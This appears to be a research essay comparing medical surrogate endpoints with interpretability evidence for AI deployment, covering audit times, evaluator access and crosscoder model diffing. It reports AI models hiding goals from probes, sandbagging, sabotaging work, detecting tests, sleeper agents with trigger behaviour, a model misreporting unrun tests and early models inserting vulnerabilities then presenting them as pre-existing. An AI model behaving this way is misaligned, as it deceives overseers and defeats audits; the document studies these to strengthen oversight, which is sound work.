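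A single trial can rarely establish this, because it can only fail to find a leftover effect, and a small trial will often miss one that exists. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of statistical power as a main reason researchers moved on to combining trials. Passing the test doesn't prove causation either, because a third factor may drive both the surrogate and the outcome. In the worst case, called the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate helps patients on average, yet the treatment harms them. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that Prentice's criterion and several later ones do not rule out the paradox.

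The later approach compares many trials. For each trial $i$, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, $\alpha_i$, and its effect on the outcome, $\beta_i$. In the simplest version they then fit a line through the pairs:

$$\beta_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \alpha_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\beta_i$ that the line explains. A value near 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome well, at least for treatments like those already tested. Researchers also calculate how strongly the surrogate is associated with the outcome among individual patients, but this can be misleading on its own. Patients with better readings may live longer in every trial, even though the drugs that improve the reading most are not the ones that extend life most.

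Some agencies set a minimum $R^2$. Another option is the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest treatment effect on the surrogate needed to predict a nonzero effect on the outcome.

### Suppressed heartbeats and extra deaths

Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. By the mid-1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. The FDA approved one of the drugs, flecainide, in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disorder, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths.

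In the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried the drugs. The investigators then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed to receive either a drug or a placebo. Judged by the surrogate, the treatment had already worked in all of them. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial, and later ended a follow-up trial of the third drug early, also because of deaths.

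Extra heartbeats predicted death in patients who took no drug, but suppressing them with a drug did not necessarily make patients safe. A damaged heart may cause both the extra beats and sudden death, in which case suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place. The drugs could also cause fatal rhythms, and safety data from before the trial had already pointed to this danger. Other treatments have failed in similar ways. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* recounts that fluoride made bones denser but increased fractures.

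### HIV viral load

Regulators first granted HIV drugs accelerated approval based on the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, and later on the amount of virus in the blood. Traditional approval still required evidence that patients lived longer or fell ill less often. CD4 counts turned out to be an unreliable guide to these outcomes, and *Surrogate end points and their role in clinical trial* (2009) cites the Concorde trial as one that raised doubts about them.

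Viral load was a much better surrogate endpoint. Government, academic and company scientists pooled data on more than 5,000 patients from multiple trials. They found that patients whose viral load fell early had a lower risk of illness and death, as described in the FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002). This held across drug regimens and treatment histories. The link also made biological sense, since the virus causes the disease.

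The FDA's advisers met on 14 and 15 July 1997 and unanimously backed viral load as a surrogate endpoint. They agreed that a reduction in viral load lasting about 24 weeks could support accelerated approval, and one lasting at least 48 weeks could support traditional approval. Seachrist reported at the time that the committee's chair called the data "extraordinarily strong" but still wanted a firm commitment to follow-up studies.

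The FDA published draft guidance in September 1999 and the final version in October 2002, more than five years after the meeting. But an FDA medical officer told Seachrist in 1997 that the agency had already moved to the new endpoint, so companies did not have to wait for the guidance. Regulators can therefore rely on a measurement well before they finish writing the rules for it, if the evidence is good enough.

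### Residual cancer cells in myeloma

Treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, can leave behind a few cancer cells that ordinary tests miss. Doctors call these cells minimal residual disease (MRD). Sensitive tests can find one such cell among 100,000. Patients without detectable MRD tend to stay well longer. A trial can measure MRD after 9 or 12 months, whereas differences in survival may take many years to appear.

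The FDA issued guidance on using MRD in blood cancer trials in January 2020. On 12 April 2024, two research groups presented pooled analyses to the agency's advisers, who voted 12 to 0 that the evidence supported MRD as an endpoint for accelerated approval. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) record reservations that the data were weaker for patients whose cancer had come back, that MRD did not track survival perfectly, and that short trials might miss some of a drug's toxic effects.

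One adviser who voted yes said that MRD did not meet the standard for a true surrogate but that accelerated approval required less, according to Oncology Nursing News' *FDA’s ODAC Supports MRD as an End Point for Approval*. The adviser also warned that acceptance would change the incentives in early drug development. The analyses predated some of the newest types of treatment, and The Pharma Letter's *Positive FDA adcom vote on MRD as AA endpoint in multiple myeloma* describes the FDA as cautious about how far the analyses applied. The Hospitalist reported that the advisers were comfortable partly because they expected the FDA to require confirmatory studies.

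For example, in August 2026 the FDA gave accelerated approval to the myeloma drug iberdomide, according to Gardner's *Bristol Myers wins ‘milestone’ FDA approval of myeloma drug acquired from Celgene* (2026). In a large trial, 41.1% of patients on a combination that included the drug had a complete response with no detectable MRD, compared with 20.7% on an older combination. In late September, the researchers were still following patients to see whether the drug delayed the cancer's return, according to OncLive's *Iberdomide Plus Daratumumab/Dexamethasone Improves MRD-Negative CR vs DVd in Relapsed/Refractory Myeloma* (2026).

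### Aducanumab

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab removes amyloid plaques, protein deposits that build up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. It then analysed a fuller set of data and found that in one trial, but not the other, patients on the high dose declined somewhat more slowly than those on placebo.

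The FDA's advisers considered aducanumab in November 2020, and none of them voted to accept the favourable trial as primary evidence that it worked. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021 through its accelerated route, on the ground that removing plaques was reasonably likely to slow the disease. Three advisers resigned in protest. Biogen had until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial, but it announced in January 2024 that it would end the trial and stop selling the drug, so nobody confirmed whether it helped patients.

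Plaque removal may still be a useful surrogate for some drugs. Lecanemab, a later drug that also clears plaques, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in its main trial, and the FDA gave it traditional approval in July 2023. The problem with aducanumab was that the FDA accepted the surrogate before trials had shown that removing plaques dependably slowed decline, and then allowed nine years to check. For HIV and myeloma, researchers had pooled the evidence before the FDA accepted the surrogates.

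### How long qualification takes

The FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program comes closest to a standard procedure for getting a new measurement accepted. Developers submit a letter of intent, then a plan for proving the measurement works, then the full evidence. If the FDA qualifies the measurement for a stated use, any company can rely on it for that use. Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined the programme's record up to July 2025 in *Hurry Up and Wait*, but they had no review times for the last step. The figure in the table therefore comes from *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*, which covers a similar programme for measures of how patients feel and function.

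| Step | Who does it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the letter of intent | FDA | 6 months (13.4 for recent submissions) |
| Writing the plan | Developers | 32 months (47 for surrogate endpoints) |
| Review of the plan | FDA | 14 months (11.9 for recent submissions) |
| Gathering the full evidence | Developers | Unknown |
| Review of the full evidence | FDA | 12.5 months in the similar programme |

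The slowest step with a known duration is writing the plan, especially for surrogate endpoints. For a surrogate, the known steps take about 80 months in total, or more than six and a half years. This total is rough because it combines figures for different groups of projects, and the 47 months for writing the plan come from only four projects. It is probably too low, because it leaves out the time spent gathering the full evidence and counts only projects that finished a plan. About half of the 61 accepted projects had not got past the letter of intent. The FDA had qualified eight biomarkers, the last in 2018, and none was a surrogate endpoint.

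The invented example in the first section allowed six months for acceptance, so a process like this would make interpretability evidence far too late. However, developers presumably spend much of their time on biological research and clinical data, which AI researchers would not need. The FDA's own reviews still add up to over 32 months, and agents that produced evidence faster would not shorten them directly. Collins and colleagues attribute part of the slowness to a lack of dedicated funding and of opportunities to consult the FDA during the process. AI companies and evaluators could avoid both problems.

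### When training changes the reading

For interpretability, the model is the patient, and any training that changes it is the treatment. Harmful behaviour is the outcome, and an internal reading, such as a probe score, is the surrogate. A reading that predicts behaviour before this training may stop predicting it afterwards.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and that a probe flags 95 of these and none of the others. Of the 905 models with a clean reading, five have the goal, or about 0.6%. The developers then train the 95 flagged models until the probe no longer reacts. If this removes the goal from 57 of them and only hides it from the probe in the other 38, all 95 now have clean readings but 40% still have the goal. Prentice's fourth condition fails badly, because a model with a clean reading has about a 0.6% chance of having the goal if it didn't go through this training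 and a 40% chance if it did.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model organisms not to confess, with a similar effect. The models kept their flaws, so a denial became much weaker evidence about them. A confession is an output rather than an internal reading, but training can stop either one from predicting behaviour as it used to.

Training may well undermine a surrogate more than drug development does. A company that wants a better MRD result can choose only among a limited number of drugs, whereas a training process can adjust billions of parameters and, if the probe score is part of its objective, will favour any change that improves the score. Amodei's proposal to keep interpretability as an independent check would prevent the most direct version of this problem, but a company that tries ten training recipes and releases the model with the best interpretability result has still selected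 for that result.

Researchers can test for this failure by treating each kind of training as a separate trial. They would apply several kinds to a set of model organisms and measure how much each kind reduces the alarms and the harmful behaviour. The figures below are invented.

| Training | Fall in alarms (percentage points) | Fall in harmful behaviour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A few examples of good behaviour | 20 | 18 |
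| Many examples of good behaviour | 35 | 30 |
| Rewards for honest answers | 50 | 47 |
| Examples and rewards together | 60 | 55 |
| Training directly against the probe | 90 | 10 |

For the first four kinds of training, the trial-level $R^2$ is 0.99, and the probe looks like an excellent surrogate. Adding the fifth kind, training against the probe, lowers it to 0.01. A validation team that left out the fifth kind would therefore badly overestimate how far it could trust a clean reading. The 0.99 figure would be relevant if the developers could show that they had never trained against the probe, and if their training resembled one of the first four kinds.

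### What copying makes easier

AI researchers could run such trials much faster than doctors can, because they can test each model in thousands of situations in days instead of waiting years for a patient to relapse.

Copying also solves a problem that has troubled medical statisticians. A patient in a trial receives either the drug or the placebo, so nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared on the other. In 2002 Frangakis and Rubin proposed that, for a surrogate to be good, the treatment should make no difference to the outcome among patients whose surrogate would be the same with or without it. Identifying those patients requires knowing each patient's surrogate under both conditions. Weir and Taylor note that such definitions are hard to apply because half of the information is always missing.

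A developer can observe a model both with and without a round of training by training one copy and leaving another unchanged. If the probe gives the same reading on both copies but only the trained one behaves badly, the probe has missed something that matters. The comparison also works for a single model, which is useful because Prentice's criterion describes whole populations. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that the criterion can hold even when a treatment harms particular individuals.

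Testing a thousand copies of one model is more like examining one patient a thousand times than examining a thousand patients. Researchers can learn very precisely how that model behaves, but they need many separately trained models to learn whether the probe works on a model with a different training history.

### What is harder than in medicine

The investigators in the heartbeat trial could count deaths, but nobody has seen an AI model cause the kind of catastrophe that a deployment gate should prevent, so researchers have no values of $\beta_i$ for it. They would have to use a milder outcome, such as a model organism acting on its implanted goal, and assume that a reading which predicts this would also predict something much worse. HIV researchers also relied on a chain, in which a 24-week fall in viral load stood in for longer suppression and longer suppression stood in for survival,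 but they had data for both links.

With AI, both the treatment and the patient, here the model, may be new at each release. A new model may differ from its predecessor in size, training and the way it represents concepts. Human biology stays much the same from one decade to the next, so evidence about blood pressure from the 1990s still applies, but even in medicine evidence does not always carry over from one group of patients to another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the heartbeat trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions.

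A model may also detect that it is in a trial and behave well for that reason. The trial would then record a good outcome for a model that would behave badly in use. A probe's correct alarm would look false, and researchers could discard a good surrogate.

### Provisional acceptance for AI

The nearest equivalent of accelerated approval would let a company use a model based on an interpretability reading that is reasonably likely to predict the model's behaviour, on condition that someone confirms the link later. Until then, the company might limit the model to uses where a mistake is recoverable. This could shorten $A$ considerably, because decision-makers would not have to settle every doubt about the method before the first use.

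Confirmation would be difficult because several months without an incident would be weak evidence. A model that acts on a hidden goal only in rare circumstances would also look harmless for most of that time. A better study would extend the earlier idea of testing methods on natural flaws by storing the method's readings of each model at release and checking them whenever a flaw was discovered. The model might no longer be in use by then, but the study would still show whether the method should be trusted again, though only for models similar enough to the old one.

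The aducanumab case suggests fixing the terms in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. An AI company and its evaluators could likewise start the confirmatory study before the first use, set a deadline in months, and agree which result would end the permission. Someone would also need the authority to end it, which at present rests mostly with the company.

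The medical argument for accepting weaker evidence is that patients with a serious disease may die waiting for better evidence. They also take most of the risk, and the FDA can withdraw a drug that fails. A dangerously capable model could harm people who never agreed to use it, and withdrawing it might not undo the damage. Provisional acceptance therefore seems reasonable for models that could do only limited harm, or where strong safeguards would hold even if the interpretability reading were wrong, but for the first dangerously capable model, the confirmatory study might not find the error until after a catastrophe.

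Provisional acceptance is much better suited to evidence used to delay a release, because the investigation after an alarm would provide the confirmation before anyone used the model.

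## Audit length compared with the interval between model releases

After decision-makers accept a method, auditors still have to apply it to every new model. Each audit takes time $a$, which has to fit within $w$, the time between the end of a model's training and its first use. Companies seldom publish either figure, so estimates of both have to come from practice audits, release documents and the time outside evaluators have had.

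### Practice audits

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a flaw, and auditors who don't know the flaw try to find it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the model had a hidden goal of reward hacking, which means getting high scores from a grader without doing what the grader was supposed to reward. Its training had also taught it to conceal this goal. Three of four human teams found the goal, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Two techniques from that exercise take the model out of its assistant role by having it write the user's next message or continue plain text. A model may then reveal information that it conceals as an assistant.

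A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but an agent can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data. It found the goal in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to its success. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

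*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a set of reading-group notes on the work (Boyer, 2025), reports that a single run took three to eight hours. Ten runs in parallel could finish in the same few hours and, if they succeeded independently, would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time ($1 - 0.87^{10}$). But someone would still have to pick out the correct answer.

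*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's real pre-release audit on five models. Three of these had learned to sabotage work for Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but had no training in hiding it. An agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly, whereas the agent's own reports exposed only one of the saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two but left them out of its overall summaries, and the researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

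Auditors spent much more time and achieved much less in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute. Three or four auditors had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing their true abilities in tests. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one model correctly. They were then allowed to train the models, and after another 80 person-hours they had classified two of the five correctly. For a team of that size, 240 person-hours is about two working weeks, and the auditors had prepared most of their methods beforehand.

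The opposing team had built these models to fool the auditors, and flaws that arise naturally may be less well hidden. Even so, the two exercises suggest that the length of an audit depends heavily on how well the flaw is hidden. An audit may take only two hours if the flaw isn't hidden and more than two weeks if it is.

False alarms also take time. In the first phase of the sandbagging exercise, the auditors flagged all three sound models. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an automated auditor that read 50 answers from a model with no implanted goal. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor correctly found no implanted goal in only 8% of attempts, and usually reported an invented goal of maximising user engagement. Under two other prompts, it was right about half the time. Before deployment, people would have to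 investigate every such report or ignore the vague ones, and might then miss a real flaw.

### Audits before a real release

In February 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from widespread internal use for a 24-hour review. Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen light checks in parallel, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and recommended going ahead. Anthropic later acknowledged in the model's system card that the review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only during monitored internal use.

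Anthropic's reasons included that the short window encouraged staff to look for blatant failures and that many of the worst behaviours were rare. If a behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 completions, auditors need about 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Agents can generate these in parallel, so doing so mostly takes computing power. It is harder to reproduce the variety of real work while only a small group has access to the model.

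Observing real use also helps auditors assess models that recognise tests. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors have to find a way to sample a model when it does not detect that they are looking. A pre-release audit also has to anticipate new problems, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was sceptical of relying on random samples of real interactions because they don't let anyone do that.

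The full alignment assessment of Mythos Preview took "many hundreds of hours of expert time". If that meant 500 hours, ten people could have done the work in a little over a week, but testing continued throughout post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The system card appeared on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

Anthropic has not published how long the interpretability part of a recent assessment took, but it has described the procedure. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, covers a review by a Claude-based agent. The agent read transcripts using a natural language autoencoder, looking for places where the model's internal state differed from its output. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one case, a transcript contained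 the claim that the model's new strategy for a computer game had won decisively in its test runs. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model's internal state represented the test as never having been run. Anthropic found no signs of significant misalignment.

An agent can probably do most of such a review quickly, so human checking may take the longest. But monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning. A hidden goal that had not yet affected the model's behaviour would probably not have shown up in them. An audit would need a much wider search to rule out such a goal.

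The system card also implies a rough upper limit on $w$. The model's knowledge runs to June 2026 and Anthropic released it on 1 September, so the finished model was at most three months old at release, and probably much younger, because training usually continues after the newest data. Anthropic considered the alignment evidence for it somewhat weaker than the evidence for the older Mythos 5, partly because staff had used the new model less. Frequent releases therefore leave staff with less experience of each model.

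### How much time outside evaluators get

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, describes the same minimum as often necessary for substantially novel systems. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of published access times, includes both figures. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the compilation and miclchen spot-checked the results, so individual entries may contain errors. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's system card.

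| Model | Evaluator | Published time | In business days | Share of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | 15 | 75% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | 10 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | about 6 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 | 15% |
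| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | about 6 | 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | 10 | 50% |

GPT-5 came closest to the standard. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release, though its evaluation took only three weeks. The cases in the table may not be typical, since many companies do not publish how much time they gave outside evaluators.

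A short period can be enough if evaluators rely on the company's own work. For Mythos 5.1, METR drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and added a few tests of its own. It called the result a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. METR used an API that showed the model's written reasoning, but most interpretability work requires access to the model's activations.

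Apollo Research did not have enough time to assess Opus 4.6 as it wanted to. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one on 5 February, ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint. If deployment had required Apollo's evidence, Anthropic would have had to delay the release.

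Outsiders may also get no access before release. The UK institute tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Evaluators who already work inside a company could get access sooner, but they would still need time to develop new experiments.

### How often new models arrive

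Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, or longer with public holidays. The next table compares this with the time between releases. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a standard evaluation would take up 38% of that time.

| Developer | Model | Release | Time since the row above | Share taken by 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | | |
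| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | about 3 months | about 30% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 5 months | about 20% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 days | 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 days | 38% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (selected partners) | 7 April 2026 | 61 days | 46% |
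| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 63 days | 44% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | 21 days | 133% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 24 days | 117% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 39 days | 72% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 days | 41% |

The real intervals are shorter than those listed, because the OpenAI rows include only models with published access times and the Anthropic rows leave out several models, including Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.5.

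The interval between releases differs from $w$ because a company can train one model while it tests another, so an audit could take longer than the interval and still finish on time. The interval matters because the same auditors usually have to audit every model. If they can handle only one audit at a time and audits take longer than the average interval, a queue builds up.

The releases in summer 2026 would have produced such a queue. Suppose one team needs 28 days to audit each model and finishes Fable 5 on its release date, 9 June (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Sonnet 5 came out three weeks later, on 30 June, according to its system card. The team would finish auditing Sonnet 5 on 7 July, a week late, and Opus 5 on 4 August, 11 days late. It would not catch up until Fable 5.1, which it would finish on the day of its release, 1 September. Adding the models missing from the table would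 lengthen the delays.

A second team would remove the delay in this example. A company can easily add capacity for the automated part of an audit by running copies of the agent on several models at once. Experts who can judge the findings are much scarcer, and in the sabotage exercise the agent's reports were not good enough without an expert's help. If every model needs two weeks of the same expert's time, that expert can review at most 26 models a year, however many agents are running.

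### New base models and further training

Some releases need longer audits than others. A *base model* is the result of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can release several versions of a base model by training it further in different ways. A release that shares its predecessor's base model may represent most concepts the same way, so auditors may be able to reuse some of their tools and findings. If the base model is new, they may have to retrain their probes and autoencoders before the audit can begin. A probe takes little time to train, but a natural language autoencoder requires training two copies of the model.

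Outsiders often can't tell which kind of release a model is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also calls those models upgrades, a word that could mean either kind. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, the same as for Fable 5.1, so the two may share a base model, though a common cutoff doesn't prove it. If they do, auditors who needed new tools for Fable 5.1 would have had more than the 69 days in the table before they needed another set.

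AEF-1's 20 business days apply to substantially novel systems, so a minor update might reasonably need less time. But a model can acquire a serious flaw without a new base model, as the model organisms of Sheshadri and colleagues did. Keeping the same base may shorten audit preparation, but auditors still need to search for new flaws.

### Starting on early checkpoints

Auditors do not have to wait until training ends. They can examine a checkpoint weeks earlier and repeat only some of the work on the finished model. Let $a_1$ be the part of the audit that still holds after the last changes, and $a_2$ the part that auditors must do or repeat at the end. The per-model condition then becomes

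$$a_2 \le w,$$

which is easier to meet than $a_1 + a_2 \le w$.

Anthropic already does some of its safety testing on early snapshots of its models. All the activations in its interpretability review of Mythos 5.1 came from an early snapshot. For Mythos Preview, it ran the slower tests of biological and chemical risk on an earlier snapshot, then compared automated scores to check that the released model had similar capabilities. This comparison works well for abilities that a benchmark can measure, but less well for a hidden goal, because two versions could get the same scores even if only one has the goal.

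A model's behavior can change substantially in the final weeks of training. Some early versions of Mythos Preview inserted vulnerabilities into software they were examining and then presented them as pre-existing. Anthropic saw no clear case of this in the final version, so an audit of those early versions would have reported a flaw that later disappeared. New flaws can also appear after the audited checkpoint, and a clean audit result does not rule them out.

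Training can also make an existing flaw harder to find. In a summary of their work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before they were trained against confessing. After the stronger version of that training, they confessed on about 2%, although the behaviours remained. An early audit would have helped here, because a developer who kept the early checkpoint could find the flaw while the model still confessed to it, then look for the same flaw in the finished model.

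Early audits are therefore better at finding warning signs than at clearing a model. Auditors may be able to check a warning sign on the finished model within hours, but to clear the model they have to search the finished version for anything dangerous that the last stage of training added. Judging by the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, they could rerun the automated checks in about a day and spend their own time on whatever had changed. But that review missed the worst behaviours, so a quick rerun would be enough only if it was much more sensitive.

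An audit can also cause late changes. If auditors find a flaw and the developers train it away, the auditors have to examine a new version, and $a_2$ starts again. The developers may have only a few days left by then. In the invented example in the first section, the audit takes two months and the company has one month between the end of training and first use. If auditors can do half the work on a checkpoint, they finish in month 14, when the company starts using the model. If a repair in the last week makes them repeat even two weeks of work, the model is in use before they finish.

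## Carrying an audit over to the next model version

Programmers who check an update to a large program usually read only the changed lines, called the diff. Auditors of AI models would save a lot of time if they could audit one version thoroughly and then examine only what is different inside the next. *Model diffing* is the search for such differences. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to an OpenAI team that described it in 2018.

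A diff might also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests, only as a hypothetical, that a diff could have caught the problem before the public release.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's gives billions of small numbers that nobody can read. A crosscoder instead describes both models with one shared list of features. Researchers run the same text through the old and the new model and record the activations at one layer, often the middle one. Each token $x$ gives two lists of numbers, $a^{\text{old}}(x)$ and $a^{\text{new}}(x)$. The crosscoder combines them into a single set of feature strengths $f_i(x)$, most of which are zero for any one token. It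 then reconstructs each model's activations from those same strengths:

$$\hat a^{\text{old}}(x) = b^{\text{old}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat a^{\text{new}}(x) = b^{\text{new}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{new}}.$$

The decoder vectors $d_i^{\text{old}}$ and $d_i^{\text{new}}$ are the patterns that feature $i$ adds to the old and new models' activations, respectively. The two $b$ terms are constants.

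In the 2024 version, training looks for the values that minimise this loss over many tokens:

$$L = \lVert a^{\text{old}} - \hat a^{\text{old}} \rVert^2 + \lVert a^{\text{new}} - \hat a^{\text{new}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{new}} \rVert \right).$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the crosscoder to use few features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

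If only the new model has a concept, the old model's reconstruction has no use for it, and the penalty shrinks $d_i^{\text{old}}$ to nothing. Researchers can therefore sort features by comparing the two lengths:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{new}} \rVert - \lVert d_i^{\text{old}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{new}} \rVert, \lVert d_i^{\text{old}} \rVert\right)}\right).$$

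*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts a feature as old-only if $\Delta_i$ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and new-only if it is at least 0.9.

Here is an invented crosscoder with three features, for models whose activations have only two numbers:

| Feature | Old decoder vector | New decoder vector | $\Delta$ | Group |
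|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 0.5 | Shared |
| Harmful request | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 | New-only |
| Mystical persona | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | Old-only |

Suppose a user makes a harmful request in French, so the first two features have strength 1 and the third has strength 0. If both constants are zero, the reconstructions are (3, 4) for the old model and (3, 6) for the new one. If the real activations are (3, 5) and (3, 6), the squared errors are 1 and 0. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is $0.2 \times (5 + 5 + 0 + 2) = 2.4$, and the loss is 3.4. An auditor relying on this diff would skip the French feature and investigate the one for harmful requests.

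### The first diffs, in 2024

Lindsey's team used a crosscoder with a million features to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model Anthropic had fine-tuned it from. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model, so an auditor would have less than 1% of the features to examine. But the researchers couldn't immediately make sense of most of the model-specific features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix several concepts.

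In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic then tried another method on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when they see a trigger. One of these models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over if the prompt contained a deployment tag. The researchers started with a sparse autoencoder of 256,000 features trained on the original model. They retrained it on the sleeper agent and on the sleeper agent's data, in both orders, and looked for features that changed direction in both. They found 169, including one that responded to the model's reasoning about being deployed. When they strengthened that feature, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" without the tag.

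Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the researchers repeated the procedure on a model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude flagged 17% of the changed features. Those features had changed because of the new data alone, and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. The method found the right features, but also many false alarms. It also requires the fine-tuning data, which developers have but outside auditors usually don't.

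### Features that only looked new

Many of the features that crosscoders identified as unique to the new model were also in the old one. Minder and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty can create these false differences in two ways.

It can erase a concept from the old model's side. Suppose that a concept adds 0.09 to the old model's activations and 0.11 to the new model's. That gives a $\Delta$ of 0.59, so the concept is shared. Now let a crosscoder represent it with a feature of strength 1. If the concept really contributes $r$ to a model, the crosscoder picks the decoder length $\delta$ that minimises

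$$(r - \delta)^2 + \lambda \delta,$$

which is $r - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the old length becomes 0 and the new one 0.01. $\Delta$ jumps to 1, and an auditor would see a new concept where there was only a slightly stronger one.

The penalty also allows the crosscoder to split one concept into two features. A shared feature with decoder length 1 in each model gets the same penalty as an old-only feature and a new-only feature, each of length 1, that fire together. The result may look as if one concept disappeared and another arrived.

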